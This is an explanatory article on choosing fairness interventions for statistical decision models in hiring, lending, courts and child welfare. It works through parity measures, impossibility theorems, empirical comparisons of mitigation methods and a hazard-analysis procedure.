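# Assessing the Domain Before Applying a Fairness Method to High-Stakes Algorithms

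## What fairness interventions are and why the measures conflict

Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and who goes free before trial. Such a model learns from past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is for each new person. Selection rates and error rates often differ between protected groups, which are defined by characteristics covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex or age. A fairness intervention is a change to the data, the model or the decision rule that aims to reduce such a disparity. Researchers have published hundreds of these interventions, most in the past decade. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, trace the subject to the 1960s, when psychometricians began to study whether educational tests were fair by checking how well they predicted later performance.

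Each intervention makes some quantity more equal between groups, but this usually makes another quantity less equal. Choosing a method therefore also means choosing which inequality to leave in place. A domain assessment is a study of the decision, its setting, its data and its consequences, done before choosing a method. Part of the case for doing one is arithmetic that requires only a few definitions.

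### From a score to a decision

The target variable is what the model learns to predict, such as repayment of a loan within two years. The label is the recorded value of that variable for one person, which may differ from what really happened. The model gives each new applicant a score, usually the estimated probability of the outcome. The lender or employer then sets a threshold and selects everyone at or above it.

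The natural default is to apply the same threshold to everyone. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this gives the decision-maker the greatest total benefit, both overall and within each group, if the scores are close to the true probabilities and a given kind of mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects. Either condition can fail. In their example, refusing a loan for a degree may do far more damage than refusing one of the same size for a holiday home.

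Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and the target variable is whether an applicant would do the job well. Suppose also that we know this for all 2,000 applicants, although in practice nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In group A, 500 would do the job well, and in group B, 200 would. Those shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. Selecting an applicant who would do the job well is a true positive, selecting one who would not is a false positive, and rejecting one who would is a false negative.

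| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Capable applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Selected applicants (selection rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of selections that are correct | 80% | 80% |

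The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of capable applicants whom the employer selects, or 400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other applicants whom it selects, or 100 of 500 in group A and 40 of 800 in group B. The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV). "Positive" means only that the predicted outcome occurs, even if that outcome is bad. When a court's tool predicts rearrest, the positive outcome is rearrest, and selection may mean jail.

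### Four measures of parity

Write D = 1 for selection, Y = 1 for a true outcome, and A for the group, which takes the value a or b. P(D = 1 | A = a) is then the probability of selection for a member of group a. Four measures recur in research and practice:

- Demographic parity, equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).
- Equal opportunity, equal true positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
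- Equalised odds, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Predictive parity, an equal share of correct selections: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

The employer's results satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity. They fail demographic parity because the selection rates are 50% and 20%, and equalised odds because the false positive rates differ.

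Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as replacements for demographic parity, to which they had two objections. First, an employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the percentages selected match. This can happen without any ill will when the model has seen few examples from one group. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfectly accurate model, which here would select 500 people from A and 200 from B. However, demographic parity does not use Y, which Mitchell and colleagues note is an advantage when the labels are less accurate for one group than for the other, or when the difference in outcomes is itself the result of injustice.

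The measures also reflect different people's positions. A capable applicant wants to know how likely capable applicants are to be selected, which is the true positive rate. The employer knows only whom it selected and wants to know what share of them will perform well, which predictive parity equalises across groups.

Two other definitions of fairness concern individuals rather than group averages. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, means that similar people receive similar treatment, under a measure of similarity that someone must specify for the task. Counterfactual fairness means that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Applying it requires a causal model of everything that group membership affects.

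### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law makes its own distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this as a difference between process and outcome.

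An employer that never recorded anyone's group could still end up with the selection rates in the table above, and a regulator would notice them. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, has a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Group B's rate is two-fifths of group A's. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) points out that demographic parity is a stricter version of the same comparison.

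Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does little to help, because other features act as proxies for it, as postcode does for race. With enough of these proxies, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, a model can infer a person's group almost as well as if the characteristic had been left in. Ferrara adds that deletion does not even guarantee an equal process. A model may favour one group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that both groups are selected at the same rate while their members face different rules.

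### Three places to intervene

An intervention can act on the training data, on the training itself, or on the decisions that follow.

Reweighting acts on the data. It leaves every label alone and changes how much each past case counts. In the version that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders devised, the weight of a case is the frequency one would expect for its combination of group and label, if the two were unrelated, divided by the frequency in the data:

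weight = (share of the group × share of the label) / (observed share of the combination)

The 2,000 applicants can serve as training data. Half belong to group B and 35% of all applicants are capable, so if group and ability were unrelated, capable members of B would make up 17.5% of the data. They actually make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 1.75. Capable members of A make up 25% and get a weight of 0.7. The remaining applicants get 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 35%. The method works with any model that can take the weights into account, according to its entry in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods.

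A model trained on such data tends towards equal selection rates, even if its designers did not intend demographic parity. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect when base rates really differ. The study used simulated data with accurate labels, in which between 7% and 14% of each group had the outcome, and compared models trained with and without the weights. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, but partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. The effect was largest when that group was a minority. Its false negative rate then rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, and this rise accounted for roughly three-quarters of the improvement in parity. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team monitoring only accuracy would have missed this harm. Real labels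 may be less accurate than the simulated ones. The paper notes that if a group's cases go unrecorded because its members are seldom screened, the group appears to have a low base rate, and the same weights may then partly correct the error.

A constraint changes how a model is trained. Training ordinarily seeks the model with the fewest errors. Agarwal and colleagues restrict that search to models that keep a chosen gap, such as the difference in selection rates, below a set tolerance. In each round, their procedure trains a model, finds the constraint that the models so far violate most, and adjusts the penalty for selecting or rejecting each training case to reduce that violation. The final classifier makes each prediction with a model drawn at random from those trained in the different rounds, which can achieve a better balance of accuracy and parity than any single model. A designer can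 loosen the tolerance to regain accuracy. The method handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It cannot handle predictive parity, because that measure is calculated only over the people the model selects, and that set changes with every new model.

Group-specific thresholds act on a model's decisions. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and give each group its own cut-off. For equal opportunity, the thresholds are moved until the groups' true positive rates are equal. Equalised odds requires the false positive rates to be equal too, and the decision-maker may have to randomise decisions for some applicants to achieve this. The technique needs no retraining, which makes it practical for a firm that buys its scores from another company. But the firm must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it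 may not. It will also treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which raises the question of disparate treatment.

### Why the measures cannot all hold

The employer's false positive rates, 20% and 5%, might look like a defect that a cleverer threshold could cure. They follow from the other figures in the table. Let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The group then has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. Among the selected applicants, the ratio of false positives to true positives is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions for the ratio equal gives

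FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups because predictive parity and equal opportunity hold, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), the odds of being capable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over a tool that scores criminal defendants. One side had measured error rates, while the other had measured the share of correct predictions.

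The identity also shows how large the problem is. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the odds are four times as high in one group as in the other, and so is the false positive rate. If the base rates were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be about 5.6% and 5%, a gap few people would object to.

Chouldechova lists the possible responses to this conflict, and each has a drawback. The employer can accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table. It can keep predictive parity and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but the identity then fixes group A's true positive rate at 20%, and the employer finds only 100 of the 500 capable applicants instead of 400. (Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% instead is impossible because it would require a true positive rate of 320%.) Or it can give up predictive parity. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of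 20% in both groups, the employer selects 160 capable and 160 incapable applicants from group B, so only half of its selections from that group are correct, compared with 80% in group A.

A more accurate model makes the last of these trade-offs less severe. If the employer could cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and still find 80% of the capable applicants, equalised odds would hold with no loss to group B, though 94% of the applicants selected from group A would then be capable, compared with 80% from group B. Hardt and colleagues see it as a merit of their measures that the burden of poor prediction shifts to the decision-maker, who can collect better data.

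Demographic parity also conflicts with other measures. Suppose the employer selects 200 people from each group, and 80% of those selected are capable. Selection rates and predictive values now match, but a capable applicant from group A has a 32% chance of selection and one from group B an 80% chance. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by 0.3 × (TPR − FPR), where 0.3 is the difference in base rates. This difference is zero only if the employer selects capable and incapable applicants at the same rate, for example by drawing lots.

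### When the conflict disappears

The identity implies that equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal, the rule makes no false positives (PPV is 100% and FPR is zero whatever the base rate), or the rule finds no true positives, which makes it useless.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a companion result about three conditions on scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires that people who are truly positive have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same of people who are truly negative. All three can hold together only if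 the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof can be worked through with the employer's figures. Let x be the average score of incapable applicants and y the average score of capable ones. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for group A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means every incapable applicant scores zero and every capable one scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many values of x and y would satisfy them.

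Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so settling for rough equality does not avoid the problem. Their theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with a panel of experienced recruiters would not remove the conflict.

### What the mathematics leaves open

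These results show that someone has to choose between the measures, but not how to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they make no recommendation about which condition to give up, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems also take the labels and the base rates as given. If group B's 20% reflects supervisors who mark its members down, the identity still holds, but it describes the supervisors' opinions rather than ability. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit on all measures that use only decisions, outcomes and groups. Two situations with different causes can produce identical figures, so no such measure can distinguish them, even when most people would judge them differently.

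The same table could describe defendants instead of applicants, with rearrest in place of good work and detention in place of a job. In hiring, false positive rates of 20% for group A and 5% for group B mean that unsuitable applicants from group A are four times as likely to be hired as those from group B. In court, the same rates mean that defendants from group A who would not have been rearrested are four times as likely to be detained as those from group B. An employer might decide to accept that gap, but a court would have a much harder time defending it, even though the equation is the same in both cases.

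## Why the assessment should come before the choice of method

An employer and a court with identical error rates can have good reason to respond to them differently. More generally, the argument for assessing the domain before choosing a fairness intervention has three premises. The same gap between groups can have different causes, every intervention relies on assumptions about the cause and about the accuracy of the labels, and closing a measured gap does not necessarily make anyone better off. If these premises are true, the gap alone is not enough to choose a method.

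### The same gap can have different causes

Suppose the labels in the employer's table came from supervisors' ratings. If the ratings are accurate, equal opportunity holds. But suppose the supervisors overlooked 300 capable people in group B, so that 500 are capable rather than the recorded 200. The table would be the same, and the employer would still select 200 people from group B. Even if all 200 were capable, the employer would have found only 40% of that group's capable people, compared with 80% in group A.

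The right response also depends on whether the ratings are accurate. If they are, selecting 500 people from each group means taking at least 300 from group B who cannot do the job. The same selection could give capable people in both groups an equal chance if the ratings are inaccurate. The employer cannot determine which situation it is in by any calculation on the table, which is the limit that Hardt and colleagues proved.

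Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that US universities depart from demographic parity both between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. Black students' under-representation stems from well-documented discrimination, whereas East Asian students appear to do better than white students despite a history of discrimination against them. A parity rule would require changing admissions in both cases.

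Disparities with different causes do not always need different remedies. For example, a city with scarce help to offer may want to reach the same share of people in need in every group, whatever made the shares unequal. So the cause of a disparity may or may not affect the choice of remedy, and someone has to examine the setting to find out.

### Every method relies on assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision should depend on from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might want applicants with perseverance, for example, but have only their scores on a survey about it. The paper calls a rule f fair if people who are truly similar receive similar decisions. For chosen tolerances ε and ε′, and any two people x and y,

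if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′,

where the first distance is between their true qualities and the second is between their decisions.

The college can guarantee this only if its measurements are accurate enough that the distance between any two people in the data is close to the true distance. Friedler and colleagues call this assumption "what you see is what you get". Methods that aim to remove discrimination between groups need another assumption, "we're all equal", under which the groups have similar abilities and any difference in the data comes from bias. Both assumptions concern qualities that nobody can observe directly, so the data cannot show which is true. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that individual and group measures each have versions suited to either assumption, so choosing between the two kinds of measure is not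 the same as choosing between the assumptions.

The same reweighting can therefore repair one dataset and damage another. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies training data that contain too few positive cases from one group, and uses weights to raise that group's share of positives to match the other group's. This makes sense if the true shares are equal, but if they differ, it can do the kind of harm that Ionescu and colleagues measured. Researchers seldom check which situation they are in. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on fairness methods commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

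The two assumptions are extremes, and the truth may lie between them. If 350 people in group B were capable, both the supervisors' ratings and the claim that the groups are equal would be wrong. An assessment may only narrow the range of possibilities, but that can still rule out some methods.

### Closing a gap may help nobody

Fazelpour and Lipton describe a test on real data from graduate admissions in computer science, in which a method had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. The method used applicants' subfields as a proxy for gender, raising the chances of applicants in human-computer interaction, which has attracted more women, and lowering those of applicants in machine learning. The overall rates matched, but the method penalised women in the subfields that had the fewest women.

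*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the most profitable rule satisfying predictive parity sometimes rejects the best candidates from the smaller group. Rejecting them lowers that group's share of correct selections to the larger group's level, and the decision-maker keeps the larger group's best candidates. Parity can also come from levelling down, which makes one group worse off and no group better off, or from a change that helps people at first and harms them later.

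Closing the gap is sometimes plainly good, as when a programme starts reaching people in need whom it used to miss. But the help also has to work for them, and after-school tutoring, for example, does little for pupils who have jobs in the afternoon.

The premises hold, but they show only that whoever chooses the method needs to know more than the size of the gap. How much more they need to know depends on the setting, and even a long study may not provide that information.

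### Five traps

Programmers routinely describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or workplace, not of the software inside it. They identify five traps that result from this habit.

The framing trap is to test the fairness of the tool instead of the decisions it informs. A pretrial risk tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below a certain level, but in most places the tool only advises a judge, and judges follow the advice inconsistently. Suppose that, among defendants who would not have been rearrested, the tool recommends detaining 20% in each of two racial groups. If judges detain all of these defendants, plus one in ten of those the tool would release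 in one group, that group's detention rate rises to 28%. The two groups are then treated unequally even though the tool still meets its guarantee.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of moving a tool to a setting it does not suit. Their example is French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, where the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for electricity. Prediction software is easier to move, since the same code will run on job applicants and on defendants, but its errors have different consequences in each setting. If a résumé screen wrongly passes an applicant, the employer wastes an interview, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance at the job. Before trial, wrongly classifying a defendant as high risk can keep that person in jail. A fairness method that equalises the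 most important error in hiring may therefore equalise a less important one in court.

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. Researchers have turned the four-fifths rule into a measure they call disparate impact. In US employment law, an employer can fail that comparison and still act lawfully, because failing it only begins the inquiry. The employer can respond that its test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can then argue that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

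People also change their behaviour in response to a tool, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for criminal defendants, relied partly on a questionnaire that asked, for example, how many of the respondent's friends had been arrested. Anyone who guesses the purpose of the question has a reason to lie, and if they do, a model built on honest answers will produce wrong scores. A dangerousness score at sentencing may also lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation.

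The last trap, solutionism, is to assume that the answer must be technical. A county that wants to jail fewer people before trial could commission a risk tool, or it could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default, so that many cases would need no score. A team that starts by improving the tool never compares the two options, so Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, beginning with whether to build anything.

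Their cases illustrate the traps but do not measure how often they occur or whether teams that avoid them get fairer results. They accept that nobody can model a whole social system, and their practical minimum is to include at least one social element, such as the judge, in the system under test. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* and warned against the opposite mistake of ignoring the technology. For example, a ban on collecting ethnicity data can disable methods that need those data to prevent discrimination.

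### Harms that no comparison reveals

Fazelpour and Lipton trace such failures to a style of reasoning that political philosophers call ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just world, measures how far the real one falls short, and supports whatever reduces the difference. Fairness researchers often do the same on a small scale. They pick an ideal, express it as parity between groups, and adjust a model until the disparity disappears.

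Judging policies by how closely they match a perfectly just society can go badly wrong, even in ordinary politics. Nobody in such a society would take account of race, so abolishing every policy that does so looks like progress, even if the policy exists to repair past discrimination. Fazelpour and Lipton prefer non-ideal theory, in which one starts with an actual complaint and works out what causes the problem, who can change that cause and who has a duty to. One then treats an ideal as a hypothesis about what might help, and revises it if it does not.

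The decision-maker's duty matters because the causes of a gap may lie far from the decision. If discrimination in schools leaves one group with fewer qualifications, the gap in hiring rates does not show how much of it an employer should correct. Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the impossibility theorems as showing that a lender or employer, which controls only its own decisions, cannot simultaneously undo all the inequalities that others have produced.

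Their most striking example is a judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of the case. The release rate is zero in every group, so demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all hold, but the judge has wronged every prisoner who deserved release. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called such injustice non-comparative, because we can recognise it by knowing what a person is due, without knowing how others fared. Tests can also compare the wrong groups. For example, a test that compares only races and sexes will not detect an employer that marks down short employees.

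The judge's harshness is visible in the error rates themselves, though not in the differences between them, because the judge's false negative rate is 100%. That is a good reason to report both. But reporting both would not expose a judge who releases about the right number of people for legally irrelevant reasons.

Fazelpour and Lipton still regard parity measures as useful for spotting problems worth investigating. Their alternative is harder to apply because it requires causal knowledge of a particular society and many value judgements, and they offer no procedure that an employer could simply follow.

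### Whether one general method is enough

If one method worked nearly everywhere, much of the work of assessing a domain first would be unnecessary. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that one method might work that widely. The study covers four problems, three with government partners and one with public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for US teachers. In each, there was too little money to help everyone, so a model ranked the cases and those at the top would receive attention.

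| Problem | Predicted outcome | Cases in the data | Base rate | Places on the list | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within 12 months | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to grade |
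| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | Not fully funded within 4 months | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

Models built only for accuracy had true positive rates that were 30% to 100% higher for one group than for the other. Most attempts to remove this gap were unreliable:

- Deleting the protected characteristic narrowed the gap in the two education problems, had no effect in housing and slightly widened it in mental health.
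- Resampling the training data helped with some settings in the education problems, but never produced a fair result in the other two.
- A constraint during training narrowed the gap slightly in three problems and widened it in the fourth. It applied at the model's ordinary cut-off, not at the much higher one needed for a short list.
- Picking the least unequal of many models cost nearly half the precision (another name for the positive predictive value) in crowdfunding.

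Group-specific thresholds worked in all four problems. The team used past data to find how many places each group needed for the true positive rates to match, such as 75 and 25 out of 100. They filled those places from the top of each group's ranking in the next period. This entirely removed the gap in true positive rates in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision. Choosing a separate model for each group also worked, probably because the team combined those models using the same kind of thresholds.

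Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied the same problems earlier in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* and reported larger initial gaps of 50% to 250%. Closing them changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point. They suspect that short lists help keep the change small, because many likely cases fall just above and just below the cut-off and can be swapped. Precision may drop more when a programme can serve more people, or when the model predicts much less well for one group.

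*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a larger comparison, of 11,000 models trained on six datasets, most of them from a US census survey. Earlier comparisons had often tested fairness methods on underlying models of different quality. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this by resetting each fairness-constrained model's thresholds to maximise accuracy, which showed how good its scores were. They found that setting group-specific thresholds on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested, at every level of disparity. A team that wants to equalise error rates, knows each person's group and may lawfully use it should probably start with this method.

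However, Cruz and Hardt state that their work does not address whether error rates should be equal. Much of a domain assessment, including that kind of question, was complete before Lamba and colleagues began their comparison. Their government partners had helped define the label and choose the groups, and the partners' budgets had fixed the length of the list. For DonorsChoose, the researchers made these choices themselves. Everyone also knew that a place on the list would bring help. The team used these facts to work through a decision chart called the Fairness Tree, which led to the true positive rate as the measure because missing someone in need was the worse mistake.

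Johnson County shows how much depends on those earlier decisions. Rodolfa and colleagues found that, without correction, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white residents than for Black residents. The corrected thresholds therefore put more Black residents on the list for mental health outreach. If the police used the same list to decide whom to watch, the same correction would put more Black residents under surveillance. The label would also need to be reassessed. A jail booking is what the county hopes to prevent, but it is a poor proxy for crime if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same offence, a problem that *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) discusses.

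The objection still has some merit. If these results hold in other settings, choosing the algorithm may be the easy part, and an assessment should focus on the label, the groups and the measure.

### Delay, excuses and enforcement

An assessment takes time, and people may keep losing loans or jobs while it runs. Selbst and colleagues reply that a team that understands too little about a setting is as likely to make things worse as better, so the team should study the setting first when the stakes are high. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, offer some numerical support. Their procedure uses the gap, the reliability of the evidence, the number of people in each subgroup and the context to recommend acting, collecting more data, monitoring or doing nothing for now. In simulations, the average loss from its decisions was 19.2% lower than from intervening on the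 gap alone, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases of bias.

Simulated harms may not resemble real ones, though, and if the current process is biased, waiting lets that bias continue. Delay is hardest to defend when a remedy is easy to reverse and a mistake does little damage, as when someone is offered mental health support they don't need. A provisional fix could start in such cases while the assessment continues, but the same reasoning would not justify experimenting with detention.

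A lender that dislikes its figures can also use "context" as an excuse and keep calling for more study. Organisations can misuse metrics in the same way. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a hiring platform that declared its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. Selbst and colleagues want teams to write down what they found about each trap, including the limits of their work. Such a record makes excuses easier to spot, but it does not oblige anyone to act, and the organisation still judges itself. A fixed deadline and an outside reviewer would put more pressure on the organisation to act.

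Tailored standards are also harder to enforce than uniform ones. A regulator can check the four-fifths rule with four numbers, but to apply a tailored standard it must examine the employer's labels, applicants and reasons. US employment law combines the two by using a simple comparison to flag a case and a contextual inquiry to decide it. But a decision-maker who refuses everyone, like the parole judge, would never fail the comparison. The inquiry also needs precedents, and these are scarce. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), who work at the AI company Arthur, favour measures based on context but concede in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that technologists have too few worked examples to follow.

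## Describing the decision and asking whether to use a model at all

A domain assessment starts with a written description of the decision, before anyone builds a model or measures a gap. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) recommend beginning this way in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. Their example is a child welfare hotline, where a call worker decides which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The table extends that example to include the information needed in later steps.

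| What to write down | Possible entry for the hotline |
|---|---|
| The goal, and who set it | Protect children from immediate danger and later neglect; set by the county agency |
| What the score triggers | An investigation, if the call worker "screens in" the report |
| Whether that is a burden or a benefit | Both: it may bring the family services or lead to the child's removal |
| What is scarce | Investigators' time |
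| Who can override the score | The call worker |
| What happens today without the model | The call worker decides from the caller's allegations and the family's records |
| Who can appeal | No one, if families do not know that a score exists |

Even the goal can be hard to write down. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws on a 1959 essay by Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators rarely agree on their values before looking for a policy to match. They compare actual policies and find out what they value by choosing between them. Engineers need an objective before they can build a model, so if officials haven't settled on one, the engineers may choose it for them, sometimes by picking whatever is easiest to predict. Recording who set the goal shows whether this happened. Officials may also need to revise the recorded goal once they see which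 decisions a model would produce.

The description has to state what happens to people who receive a high score, because the same list of names can be used to help people or to surveil them, as in Johnson County. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that a decision needs a stronger justification when it imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, and when people cannot avoid it. A defendant, for example, cannot choose another court the way a job applicant can try another employer.

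Building a model costs money that could instead be used to help more people. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, helping more people does more good than identifying the neediest people more accurately. Teams often miss this option because they treat the amount of help as fixed and ask only who should get it.

The people who can override a score may affect the results more than the score does. After Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson, whose study Narayanan quotes, found that the scores were no more racially biased than judges' discretion. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

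Appeals are easy to leave out because they require staff, and saving on staff is often the reason for buying the model. According to Wang and colleagues, a fault in a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced wrong scores for some families, who could not object because they did not know about it. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data that they could not correct. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

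### Fairness Hazard Analysis

The description does not show where in the process unfair treatment might arise. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, offer a procedure for finding out. They adapted it from preliminary hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to list what could go wrong with a system before they have a detailed design. It has four steps:

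1. Model the process. The team draws a diagram of the activities, the decision points, the people and software responsible, and the information that passes between them.
2. Identify hazards. At each point, the team asks how someone could receive unfair treatment, using both published lists of causes and the staff's knowledge of what really happens.
3. Assess each hazard. The team rates its impact and likelihood and works out which later decisions it could affect.
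4. Plan changes to the process, each linked to the hazard it should reduce.

A low impact means minor unfairness to a few people, and a moderate one means a disadvantage to some people or an influence on one or more decisions. A high impact substantially changes people's treatment or opportunities, while a critical one is structural and may break the law. Likelihood runs from rare to systemic, which means that the hazard is built into the rules. The two ratings together give the risk:

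| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

An earlier paper by Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, applies the procedure to an invented hiring process. Software extracts information from CVs, an AI prescreener ranks the candidates, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview. The entry for one of its eight hazards, set out vertically, reads roughly as follows:

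| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Process step | Human recruiter |
| Hazard | Confirmation bias: recruiters rely too much on the AI ranking and disregard contrary evidence |
| Example | Recruiters interview only the top-ranked candidates |
| Root causes | Cognitive bias; design bias |
| Consequences | Amplifies bias from the prescreening; reduces accountability |
| Impact | High |
| Likelihood | Likely |
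| Risk | High |
| Spreads to | Audit records |
| Changes | A second recruiter reviews the AI shortlist independently, and the two discuss any disagreement |

The entry is specific enough to criticise, which is useful. For example, both recruiters start from the AI shortlist, so both may rely on it too much. The process might work better if one of them read the applications before seeing the ranking.

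In another entry, the prescreener favours graduates of prestigious universities, and the analysts rated the impact as "none" because the employer intended this. This is a weakness in the procedure, because an employer could dismiss almost any hazard the same way. If protected groups have unequal access to those universities, someone still needs to ask whether the preference is related to the job.

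### What the trials found

Broccia and colleagues first presented the method to two focus groups of six academics each. Participants found it clear and liked that it covered people as well as software. They also thought the ratings were subjective, and one asked how anyone could detect biases they did not know about. The ratings do depend on the version of the method. A hazard with moderate impact and possible likelihood has a medium-high risk in the earlier paper but a medium risk in the 2026 matrix.

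Two researchers then analysed recruitment at a European manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a school of a Swiss university with about 150. They interviewed one director at the manufacturer and two human resources managers at the school, mapped each process, and asked the interviewees to correct the maps. Broccia and colleagues report 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. These percentages depend on how finely the analysts divided each process and do not measure how unfair it is.

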